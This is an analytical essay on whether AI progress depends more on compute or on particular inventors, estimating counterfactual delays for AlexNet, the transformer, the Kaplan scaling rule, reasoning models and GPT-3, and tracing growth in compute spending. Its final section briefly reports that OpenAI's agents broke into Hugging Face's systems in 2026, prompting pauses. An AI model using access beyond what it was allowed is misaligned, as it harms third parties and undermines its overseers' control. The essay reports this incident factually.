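In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu argued to Patel that compute and research effort are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more useful. He observed that software has tended to improve at about the same rate as hardware, and that in AI both sped up when deep learning arrived. Most new methods come from laboratories with many chips rather than from universities. Several of the biggest, including the transformer, made better use of hardware.

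Patel was not convinced that the parallel growth of compute and progress showed that one caused the other. He pointed to laboratories that had beaten richer rivals because they had a clearer vision and concentrated their efforts. OpenAI's founders worried that Google DeepMind had much more compute, yet OpenAI overtook it. Patel thought something similar was happening between OpenAI and Anthropic.

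Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder, replied that one should expect this of complements, since either can be the bottleneck. A laboratory with plenty of chips but a dysfunctional culture will waste them. This is a fair answer to Patel, but it concedes that compute may not be the scarce input, and the compute-driven view needs it to be. If compute is scarce, losing a few good researchers hardly matters, because the others already have more ideas than they can test. But their loss could matter a lot if the scarce input is good judgement, and more chips wouldn't make up for it. Complementarity alone doesn't show which input is scarce.

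Patel also cited a survey in which AI researchers guessed that, with a thirtieth of their compute, they would make about a third of their usual progress. This suggests that thought can replace a good deal of compute. Erdil objected that each researcher was imagining a shortage that affected only them, so they could still learn from everyone else's large experiments. They could not do that if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its compute. Nobody has tested an industry-wide cut. Besiroglu said that some laboratories give their teams different amounts of compute and people, but he knew of no published results.

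### Measuring how far one can replace the other

The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily compute and researchers can replace one another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a laboratory that does the same amount of research as cheaply as possible will use σ% more compute per researcher. A higher σ means that substitution is easier, and a σ of zero means that research needs the two in fixed proportions.

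Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into a formula for research effort. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

F = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for research and L is the researchers' labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times L. The table starts with one unit of each and shows how research effort changes if the number of researchers grows while compute stays the same.

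| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is below 1, no number of researchers can fully make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Their estimate was σ = 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

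But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models kept growing. The cost of each such experiment therefore rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ = −0.10 from the same data. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

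The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and some of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. The categories may differ, but a gap this large casts doubt on the assumption. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the later paper, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

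### AI systems that do research

The distinction between compute and research labour becomes less clear when AI systems do some of the research, because a company can then use chips to add something like extra researchers by running more copies of a model. Whitfill and Wu mention an early example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. If such systems could do everything a human researcher does, the compute-driven view would become much stronger, because a company that lacked an inventor could buy compute to do an inventor's work.

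Cunningham and colleagues collect several reports from the laboratories, which suggest that the effect is already considerable. In the documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. All these figures are self-reported, and lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since an engineer can write more code without having more good ideas.

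Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the process could sustain itself. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people, each turn of this loop has to be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual effect has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

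Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's capability by about 4.5 points, by the paper's estimates. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the doubling makes it about 47% more productive. At 15% a point, the gain is about 88%. Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. They also think the effect has been growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

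Experiments could still hold it back, because if σ is low, a million artificial researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a bottleneck, but its model leaves this out and considers only when AI can replace human thought.

AI systems may also speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where testing an idea takes few resources, as when a program has to run faster but give the same answers. They expect smaller gains for new model designs, which take more resources to test. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to work that AI can make more efficient and half to work that it cannot. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, the whole run would become only twice as efficient. Progress would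 speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the other half.

In Gundlach's reconstruction, the largest gain came from the transformer, a new model design whose full value appeared only at scale. Cunningham's reasoning suggests that automated research would initially help least with discoveries of this kind. A company could use its chips to find many small improvements and still have to wait for another advance as large as the transformer.

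## How late would the breakthroughs have come without their inventors?

Another advance as large as the transformer could come soon or take a long time, depending on how many people are in a position to make it. Past breakthroughs are some guide, because the rivals who nearly made them left papers. To judge how late a breakthrough would have come without its inventors, we have to find out who else was close, what they still lacked, whether they had worked independently, and how much it would have cost them to finish.

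Sometimes nobody else was close to inventing the same method. The field could then have made up for its absence by using more compute, and it is easy to calculate how long that would have taken.

### Buying back a missing invention

Suppose a method has a compute-equivalent gain of G, and the compute in a large training run grows g-fold each year. Developers without the method need G times as much compute to match those who have it. After t years their compute has grown by a factor of gᵗ, so they catch up when gᵗ = G. Taking logarithms gives

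delay = ln(G) / ln(g)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold gain from LSTMs to early transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from correcting Kaplan's scaling rule, both at 2023 compute levels. They also cite an estimate that compute grows 4.1-fold a year. They don't convert the gains into delays, but dividing the natural logarithm of each gain by that of 4.1 gives the time compute growth would take to match it. This is about 4.2 years for the transformer (5.86 / 1.41) and 0.93 years, or about 11 months, for the scaling rule (1.31 / 1.41).

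The table adds a third case, the tenfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues cite for the move to reasoning models. The last column shows how long the delays would have been if compute had grown only as fast as its price fell under Sutton's rule of thumb.

| What the field lacks | Gain | Delay if compute grows 4.1-fold a year | Delay if compute grows 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, in 2023 | 352 | 4.2 years | 12.5 years |
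| The corrected scaling rule, in 2023 | 3.7 | 11 months | 2.8 years |
| Reasoning models | 10 | 20 months | 4.9 years |

The 4.2 years is how far LSTMs would lag behind transformers trained by Kaplan's mistaken rule. A field still using LSTMs would be about 5.1 years behind transformers trained by the corrected rule, because the gains from the transformer and the corrected rule multiply, so the delays add. It would also keep falling further behind, since by the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, LSTMs need about 1.4 years of growth in compute to make the progress transformers make in one.

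Errors in the gain have a fairly small effect on the delay. Gundlach's estimates of the total gain from all methods range from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74, but the corresponding delays range only from 4.4 to 7.4 years.

These estimates assume that nobody finds a substitute and that spending keeps growing. A substitute would shorten the delays, so the estimates are rough upper limits as long as spending does keep growing.

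### AlexNet and its rivals in Lugano

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a network of 60 million parameters trained on 1.3 million labelled pictures. According to the summary page *AlexNet*, the network's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures in that year's ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

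A group in Lugano, Switzerland, was already training networks of the same kind on graphics cards. In February 2012, months before the contest, its paper *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported matching human performance on handwritten digits and traffic signs and improving on the best known results in many other standard image tests. The group trained several deep convolutional networks on differently prepared versions of the pictures and averaged their predictions.

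Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for years that others receive credit that belongs to his laboratory, so his own history needs some caution. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he describes AlexNet as a variant of his team's network. But much of his case rests on contests that other people organised. At a traffic sign competition in 2011, his team's system from Lugano made about half as many errors as people did and a third as many as the next best neural network. In 2012 the same approach won a contest on finding dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue and another on tracing the outlines of neurons. Schmidhuber counts eight such wins from 2009 onwards.

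The rivals had the convolutional design, the graphics cards and a record of winning, but they had not shown that the approach worked on a thousand categories of everyday objects in high-resolution photographs. AlexNet also used dropout, a technique from the Toronto group that switches off random units during training so that the network memorises less. The Lugano results came before AlexNet, so they were clearly independent of it. Cost was not much of an obstacle, since AlexNet trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

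Without AlexNet, another convolutional network would probably have won the annual ImageNet contest in 2013 or 2014, a delay of one or two years. The delay without the ImageNet dataset itself is harder to estimate. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released it in 2009 after paying thousands of people online to label pictures. A large network has little chance to show its advantage on a small dataset, and far fewer groups were trying to build a large dataset than to win contests.

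### The transformer's rivals in 2017

Early in 2017 the LSTM was still the standard network for translation, but researchers had good reason to want a replacement. An LSTM reads one word at a time, so it makes poor use of graphics chips, which are fast only when they do thousands of calculations at once. Shazeer told The Batch that multiplying a single set of values by a weight matrix means spending 99% of the time fetching the matrix from memory. To make each fetch worthwhile, a developer has to process many examples together, and these soon fill the memory.

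Several groups were trying to process all the words of a sentence in parallel. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, names three earlier designs with this aim, all built from convolutions. Two had close ties to the transformer team at Google. Łukasz Kaiser, a member of the team, had co-written the Extended Neural GPU paper, and ByteNet came from DeepMind, which Google owned.

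The third came from Facebook, so it is the best evidence about an independent substitute. In *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation*, Gehring, Auli and Grangier (2016) replaced the half of a translation system that reads the source sentence with a stack of convolutions and found it very competitive with LSTMs. Six months later, and a month before the transformer paper, Gehring and Auli (2017) presented ConvS2S, a design with no recurrent part, in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. They wanted to make full use of graphics chips, much as Shazeer did.

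Vaswani and colleagues compare the systems by BLEU score, which measures how far a machine's translation overlaps with human ones.

| System | Main component | English to German | English to French | Compute for German (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google, 2016) | LSTM | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ConvS2S (Facebook, 2017) | Convolution | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Mixture of experts (Google, 2017) | LSTM | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
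| Transformer, base | Attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base transformer beat ConvS2S on translation into German with about a third of the compute, but did worse on French. The big transformer beat ConvS2S on both. A reader in June 2017 would have seen a clear improvement, but one that rival methods could approach.

The Facebook team already had most of the parts. ConvS2S ran in parallel, encoded the position of each word, and used attention to link the translation to the source sentence. It lacked self-attention, which lets each word in a text draw directly on every other word in it. A convolution covers only a few neighbouring words, so the further apart two words are, the more steps ConvS2S needs to relate them. The transformer relates them in one step at any distance. Other researchers had used self-attention for reading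 comprehension and summarisation, nearly always alongside a recurrent network. The remaining step was to drop recurrence and convolution and rely on self-attention instead.

According to a note in the paper, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, and Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first models. Shazeer proposed running several attention calculations side by side, along with two other basic features of the design. Vaswani and colleagues cite one earlier model, from 2016, that used attention without a recurrent network, and Uszkoreit had co-written that paper too. So while the parts were public, the person who had gone furthest towards using attention alone was on the team. Another team might have taken longer to think of it or published a weaker version first.

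Another team wouldn't have needed much money to develop the Transformer. The base model trained for 12 hours and the big model for three and a half days, each on one machine with eight chips. Barnett's estimate of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for all the experiments may be low, since the big model's two translation runs total 4.6 × 10¹⁹ by the figures in "Attention Is All You Need". But Google's earlier LSTM system had used three times that much to train for English to French alone.

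The transformer could have run on much older hardware. AlexNet's two graphics cards could each perform about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so together they would have needed about 12 days for the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP used to train the base model. Fitting it into their memory would have been awkward, but a patient student could have trained a small transformer in 2012. Researchers did not yet have all the ideas it needed. They introduced attention for translation in 2014, along with the optimiser that the transformer uses. The shortcut connections that make deep networks trainable followed in 2015, and layer normalization in 2016.

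The transformer therefore appeared about a year after the last of its ingredients and five years after hardware that could have trained it. This supports Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's claim that inventions come soon after they become possible. It gives less support to the compute-driven view, because a series of other people's ideas, rather than cheaper computation, made the transformer possible.

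If Uszkoreit and his colleagues had worked on something else, it seems most plausible that the transformer would have come one or two years later. The Facebook team could have tried removing the convolutions from a system that already contained attention, the kind of experiment researchers run to find out which parts matter. Or they might have kept improving convolutions for several years because each version was better than the last.

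### A scaling rule that misled the field

A shared mistake can hold a field back as much as a missing invention. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling rule that became the best-known advice on how to allocate training compute. The rule was wrong, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected it 26 months later, in March 2022.

Kaplan's small experiments were misleading for two reasons. He and his colleagues didn't count the parameters that represent individual tokens, which make up a large share of a small model but a small share of a big one. They also used a fixed-length warmup, the opening stretch of training in which the program gradually increases the size of its adjustments. This took up too much of the short runs, so the small models did worse than they should have, and larger models looked better by comparison than they were.

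Gundlach and colleagues write the rule as a formula, in which C is the training compute in FLOP:

parameters = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

tokens = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

For a run of 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about what GPT-3 took, this rule gives roughly 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI didn't follow it strictly and trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. That was still fewer than two tokens per parameter, far from Hoffmann's answer. His team's model, Chinchilla, had about 20. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and performed better.

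By Gundlach's formula, a developer who followed Kaplan's recipe exactly would have needed 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² and 11 times at the scale of GPT-3. Growth in compute takes about 20 months to make up an 11-fold difference. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that nobody knows which recipe many developers used, and GPT-3 shows that developers could depart from Kaplan's, so the real loss was probably smaller.

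During those two years, several well-funded laboratories built models with too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. The compute-driven view relies on having many laboratories, so that one finds what another misses, but this fails if they all trust the same paper. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the rule by training more than 400 models. This required a willingness to repeat an expensive experiment whose answer everyone thought they knew, but no new idea. Merton's warning about funders who refuse to pay for the same research twice applies here.

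Yet somebody would probably have found the error before long. Large models are expensive to run, which gives companies a reason to train smaller ones for longer. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) says that small models are commonly trained on far more text than would be best if training were the only cost. A company that did this to save money on answering users' questions would have noticed that its small models were better than Kaplan's rule predicted. The formula's estimate of eleven months therefore seems a sensible upper limit for the delay by 2023.

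### Reasoning models after o1

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Its developers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the steps lead to a correct answer. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, presented Kimi k1.5.

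DeepSeek and Moonshot presented similar models on the same day, so either company was clearly replaceable. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 depended on an elaborate search through possible steps or on a second model that graded each step. Both companies also managed without these, mainly by rewarding correct final answers.

It is harder to say what the four-month gap implies about OpenAI. The company kept its training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. But it published a few samples of the reasoning and a chart showing that scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more reasoning time. That chart may have been more useful than the method to a rival deciding how to use its chips. News reports had also described the project in July 2024, so other companies could have acted on them before o1 came out.

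However, DeepSeek had already started its own work. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It previewed its reasoning model that November, ten weeks after o1. That is very little time to start from nothing, so DeepSeek probably had most of what it needed by September.

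The formula gives 20 months for a tenfold gain. That may overstate the loss, because the gain includes only the pre-training compute that a reasoning model saves, not the extra compute it uses for each answer. Given DeepSeek's earlier work, the delay without OpenAI would probably have been under a year. The main uncertainty is whether DeepSeek would have kept investing heavily in reinforcement learning if nobody had shown that the results would continue to improve.

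Base models also had to be good enough to earn some reward before the method could work, and by 2024 several laboratories had such models, largely because of compute and data. The compute-driven view describes this kind of case best. Growth in compute brings many teams to the point where a fairly simple method starts to work, and the first team to try it gains a lead of months.

### Whether another architecture would have served

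If nobody had invented the transformer, another design might have taken its place. ConvS2S was the obvious candidate in 2017, and later experiments show roughly how well its successors would have performed.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained over a hundred models of ten designs, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters, all for the same number of steps. One design was a network of lightweight convolutions that Auli and other Facebook researchers introduced in 2019. At the smallest size, its loss was almost the same as a standard transformer's, 2.50 against 2.47. At the largest size, its loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49. A much smaller transformer also reached 1.75, with nearly seven times less compute per training step.

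By the formula, a sevenfold disadvantage means a delay of about 16 months, and the disadvantage would grow with further scaling. The loss may even understate the disadvantage. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the largest convolutional model scored 64.1 and the largest transformer 81.5. The convolutional model had done slightly better one size down.

Of the ten designs, the standard transformer improved most reliably with size, although it wasn't the best at every size. Between the same two sizes, the transformer improved by 8.4% and Performer, which uses an approximation to attention that takes less compute, improved by only 2.7%. These comparisons favour the transformer somewhat, because Tay and colleagues ran them in software built for a transformer and gave every design the same training schedule. Specialists in convolutions would surely have got better results from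 the convolutional designs. But the results suggest that the transformer's 2017 rivals would have been a poorer basis for scaling than their translation scores implied.

Recurrent networks have made a better comeback. Beck and colleagues compared transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, in 672 training runs on models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute they tested. The paper's authors include Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the original LSTM, and several employees of NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. The transformer they used was a Llama 2 type from 2023, not the newest available. Even allowing for these limitations, the study is good evidence that language models don't strictly need attention.

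Much of xLSTM's advantage comes from the length of the texts. In a layer that handles n tokens, each represented by d numbers, computation grows as n² × d for self-attention and as n × d² for a recurrent network, so self-attention needs roughly n/d times as much. Vaswani and colleagues translated sentences with a d of 512, and for a sentence of 50 tokens self-attention needs about a tenth of the computation. Most of Beck's models read 8,192 tokens at a time, and in a layer with a d of 4,096 self-attention then needs about twice as much. The transformer was therefore the more efficient design for the tasks of 2017, but a recurrent network can be more efficient for today's long texts.

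Nobody could have built xLSTM in its current form in 2017. Its designers gave it a parallel training mode and a memory that stores pairs of keys and values, as attention does. They placed feed-forward layers between its recurrent layers, as in a transformer, and trained it with methods refined on transformers. The study shows that a good alternative exists, but its designers had eight years of experience with the design it was meant to replace.

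The same is largely true of state-space models, which also compress everything read so far into a summary of fixed size. Their mathematics comes from the control theory of the 1960s, but Mamba, the best-known version for language, appeared only in December 2023, after several years of work on making such models trainable on modern chips. Its designers, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reported that at about three billion parameters it matched transformers twice its size.

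At least one path from 2017 could have led to designs like these without the transformer. Gehring and Auli mention a 2016 network by James Bradbury and colleagues that used convolutions to do most of its computation in parallel, with only a light recurrent step between them. Without the transformer, more researchers would have tried to scale up networks of this kind, and some version of today's parallel recurrent models might have come years earlier. The 4.2-year delay estimated for a field with only ordinary LSTMs is therefore probably too long. It is unlikely that every one of these alternatives would have gone unexplored while companies kept quadrupling their compute each year.

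### The hardware lottery

Convolutions, attention and the new recurrent networks all do well on chips that multiply large matrices, which helps explain their success. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. An idea that doesn't suit the available hardware and software may look like a failure for decades.

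Deep learning offers several examples. Researchers applied convolutional networks to speech and handwriting in the late 1980s, more than twenty years before AlexNet. Gehring and Auli cite work from 1989 on convolutions for sequences, which translation researchers largely overlooked until 2016. Schmidhuber argues that his "fast weight programmers" of the early 1990s anticipated attention. They resemble it mathematically, but there is no sign that they influenced the researchers who introduced attention for translation in 2014. If an idea can go unused for over twenty years and then succeed within a few years of the right chip becoming available, the date of its success depends more on the chip than on who first had it.

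Shared hardware supports the claim that inventors are replaceable. Everyone in the field uses much the same chips and so looks for methods that run well on them. Shazeer told The Batch that he wasted much of his first few years in deep learning on things that could never work because they weren't computationally efficient. The Facebook team had the same chips in mind when it turned to convolutions. This shared constraint makes it less surprising that the two groups finished a month apart with designs that had so much in common.

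Graphics processors multiply matrices quickly because computers draw three-dimensional scenes that way, and their makers developed them mostly for people who played games. The essay *Convergence* (2026) describes how Nvidia opened its chips to scientists from 2006 by releasing CUDA, a system for programming them to do other work. Deep learning researchers then settled on methods that ran well on those chips. The essay rejects the conclusion that hardware determined the result, partly because a computation has the same formal properties on any machine that can run it. That is true, but this section is about when the breakthroughs would have come, and a method that runs fifty times slower on the available machines will arrive later.

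The formula gives a rough idea of how much later the breakthroughs would have come without graphics chips. Suppose, for illustration, that these chips made neural networks fifty times cheaper to train than ordinary processors did. Before 2012 few people would have paid fifty times as much, so the field would have had to wait for prices to fall. If prices fell 1.6-fold a year, a fifty-fold drop would take more than eight years. That is longer than the delay from losing any of the inventors above, assuming nobody built another kind of parallel chip in the meantime.

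Without graphics cards, somebody might well have built another chip suited to neural networks. Google designed its own chips for this purpose, which also specialise in multiplying matrices, and Tay and colleagues used them for all their models. But Google began that work after graphics cards had already made deep learning successful. Nvidia's main rival, ATI, sold similar cards to the same customers, so if Nvidia had never opened its chips to other programmers, ATI might have done so within a few years. It is much less clear who would have paid to develop such chips if tens of millions of people had not bought them to play games.

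## Does the growth of compute depend on decisions?

Video game players funded the development of the chips used to train AlexNet. Since then, companies have bought more chips specifically for AI every year. The estimates of how long the field would have needed to make up for a missing invention all assume that this buying continues. The only reason Sutton gives to expect more compute is that it keeps getting cheaper.

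### Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and longer runs

If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, spending has to grow about 3.2-fold a year to make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives higher figures for both rates.

| | Older estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 4.1-fold | 5-fold |
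| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.49-fold |
| Left for spending, including longer runs | 3.2-fold | 3.4-fold |
| Share of growth from cheaper chips (log scale) | 19% | 25% |

Epoch AI separately estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which is close to the 3.4 figure. The periods don't match exactly, since the compute figure starts in 2020 and the price figure in 2023, but the falling prices Sutton describes account for only about a quarter of the growth on either set of numbers. Prices have also fallen unevenly. Compute per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

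Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or 1,600 times as much. If budgets had stayed the same and compute per dollar had grown 1.49-fold a year, that increase would have taken about 18 years instead of five.

Another breakdown by Epoch AI shows what developers did with the money. In its data, training compute grew 4.17-fold a year. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, and developers used 1.69 times as many and trained for 1.53 times as long. (The three don't multiply to exactly 4.17 because some figures are missing for many models.) Faster chips usually cost more, so the 1.41 doesn't measure the contribution of falling prices. Longer runs also cost more, since they occupy the chips for longer.

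Runs cannot keep getting longer, though. Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. A developer who starts early gets more months of training but has to use older chips and methods. Suppose chips improve 1.49-fold a year per dollar and methods threefold, and that a run can't adopt improvements once it has begun. For a run that starts T years before a fixed deadline, the useful work is proportional to

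T × e⁻ᵍᵀ, where g = ln(1.49 × 3) ≈ 1.5

This is greatest at T = 1/g, or about eight months. A developer planning to start earlier would do better to wait. Epoch AI's model is more detailed, but the reasoning is similar. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute. If runs stopped getting longer, fivefold growth would fall to about threefold, unless developers bought chips even faster.

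### The decision to train GPT-3

Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, so defenders of the compute-driven view have to explain why people kept spending more. OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 is the best-known example of a choice to spend more.

Kaplan's January 2020 paper, the source of the mistaken scaling rule, also reported that loss fell smoothly as model size, data and compute grew. Four months later, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. Several people, including Kaplan and Amodei, worked on both papers.

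"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, explains why the company trained the model. Loss had improved steadily with scale, so the researchers thought that a model's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples might improve too, and they trained GPT-3 to find out. The experiment was expensive enough that when a bug left some test questions in the training data, they reported that retraining would cost too much.

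Some of those involved had believed in scaling for years. Amodei told Patel that he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, two years before Sutton's essay. OpenAI also had money to act on the idea, because Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in July 2019.

Google, which owned DeepMind and designed its own AI chips, had far more money than OpenAI. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction. In his account, DeepMind expected to build intelligence from many separate mechanisms, as in a brain, and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, cared too much about near-term practical results. He thought OpenAI was betting, as a start-up would, that scaling would work.

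On Gwern's account, it seems that few people would have decided to train GPT-3. Outside estimates put the cost of training it at a few million dollars, which dozens of companies could have paid. If money had been the obstacle, we would expect the richest laboratory to have trained such a model first, but OpenAI was not the richest.

But rivals were already scaling up language models too. Google published T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019, and Microsoft announced one with 17 billion in February 2020. According to the GPT-3 paper, T5 took 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-3's compute. At fivefold growth a year, somebody would have reached GPT-3's compute about 17 months after T5, by March 2021, which is only ten months later than GPT-3 actually came out.

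That calculation is partly circular, because GPT-3 may itself have encouraged the spending that produced fivefold growth after 2020. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). With compute per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, compute would grow about 3.1-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes two years, so GPT-3 would have arrived about 17 months later.

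DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, using about twice as much compute as GPT-3 took. This was half a year after the GPT-3 paper, so DeepMind had the means to train at that scale. But it had already seen OpenAI's results, so we can't infer from its speed when it would have tried to do so without them.

A delay of one to one and a half years therefore seems most plausible. It could have been much longer if the other laboratories had kept looking for cleverer methods and treated each larger model as a curiosity. That attitude would have become harder to hold as models improved, because each tenfold increase in scale would have given another company a chance to notice what GPT-3 could do.

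Later events suggest that a demonstration can attract a great deal of investment. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. OpenAI's choice to release a chatbot may have brought this investment forward. But the size of the surge also suggests that investors were ready to pay once they saw a product people wanted, and another company could have released one.

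### Who pays in 2026, and what money cannot buy quickly

By 2026, capital spending on AI was close to a trillion dollars a year, according to Epoch AI. The Japanese news digest *今週のAIニュース9選* (FORSMILE, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, up 103% from a year earlier, and that the company expected $130 billion in the next. It also reports that Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares privately to seven companies when it went public in November. The buyers included Nvidia, Google and the memory maker Micron, so some of the firms that sell AI hardware now also help to pay for it.

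Much of this spending depends on future sales. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), Anthropic has committed to $895 billion of compute and OpenAI to $750 billion, while their revenues are running at about $81 billion and $70 billion a year. No single executive could easily stop this build-up, since other buyers would want the chips, but a widespread loss of confidence could, because the commitments are about ten times the yearly revenue.

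Even with confident investors and unlimited money, a laboratory would have to wait for data centres, power connections and extra capacity at memory factories. A gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make large quantities of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

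The build time also means that the compute available in 2028 depends largely on decisions made in 2025 and 2026. Meta's Hyperion site should hold the equivalent of 3.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site now. Companies have already started such projects, and much of the capacity would still arrive if they lost interest tomorrow.

The leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it, which they can't keep doing for long. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year. Starting from 10%, it would have 80% after three years and need more than the whole supply after four. Epoch AI concludes that the top laboratories' growth will then depend much more directly on total production. At 2.5-fold growth, a field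 that had only LSTMs would need 6.4 years to make up the transformer's 352-fold gain, rather than 4.2.

Developers also choose how to use the compute they have. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released half a year earlier. Epoch AI's explanation was that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better results for the time and money. GPT-5 shows that the best model of a given year need not use the most training compute, and that a laboratory can depart from the trend when another method gives better results. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs afterwards, so this wasn't evidence that scaling had ended.

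### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several laboratories held back for reasons other than cost, which tests how much their decisions matter. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused some of its research, and wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

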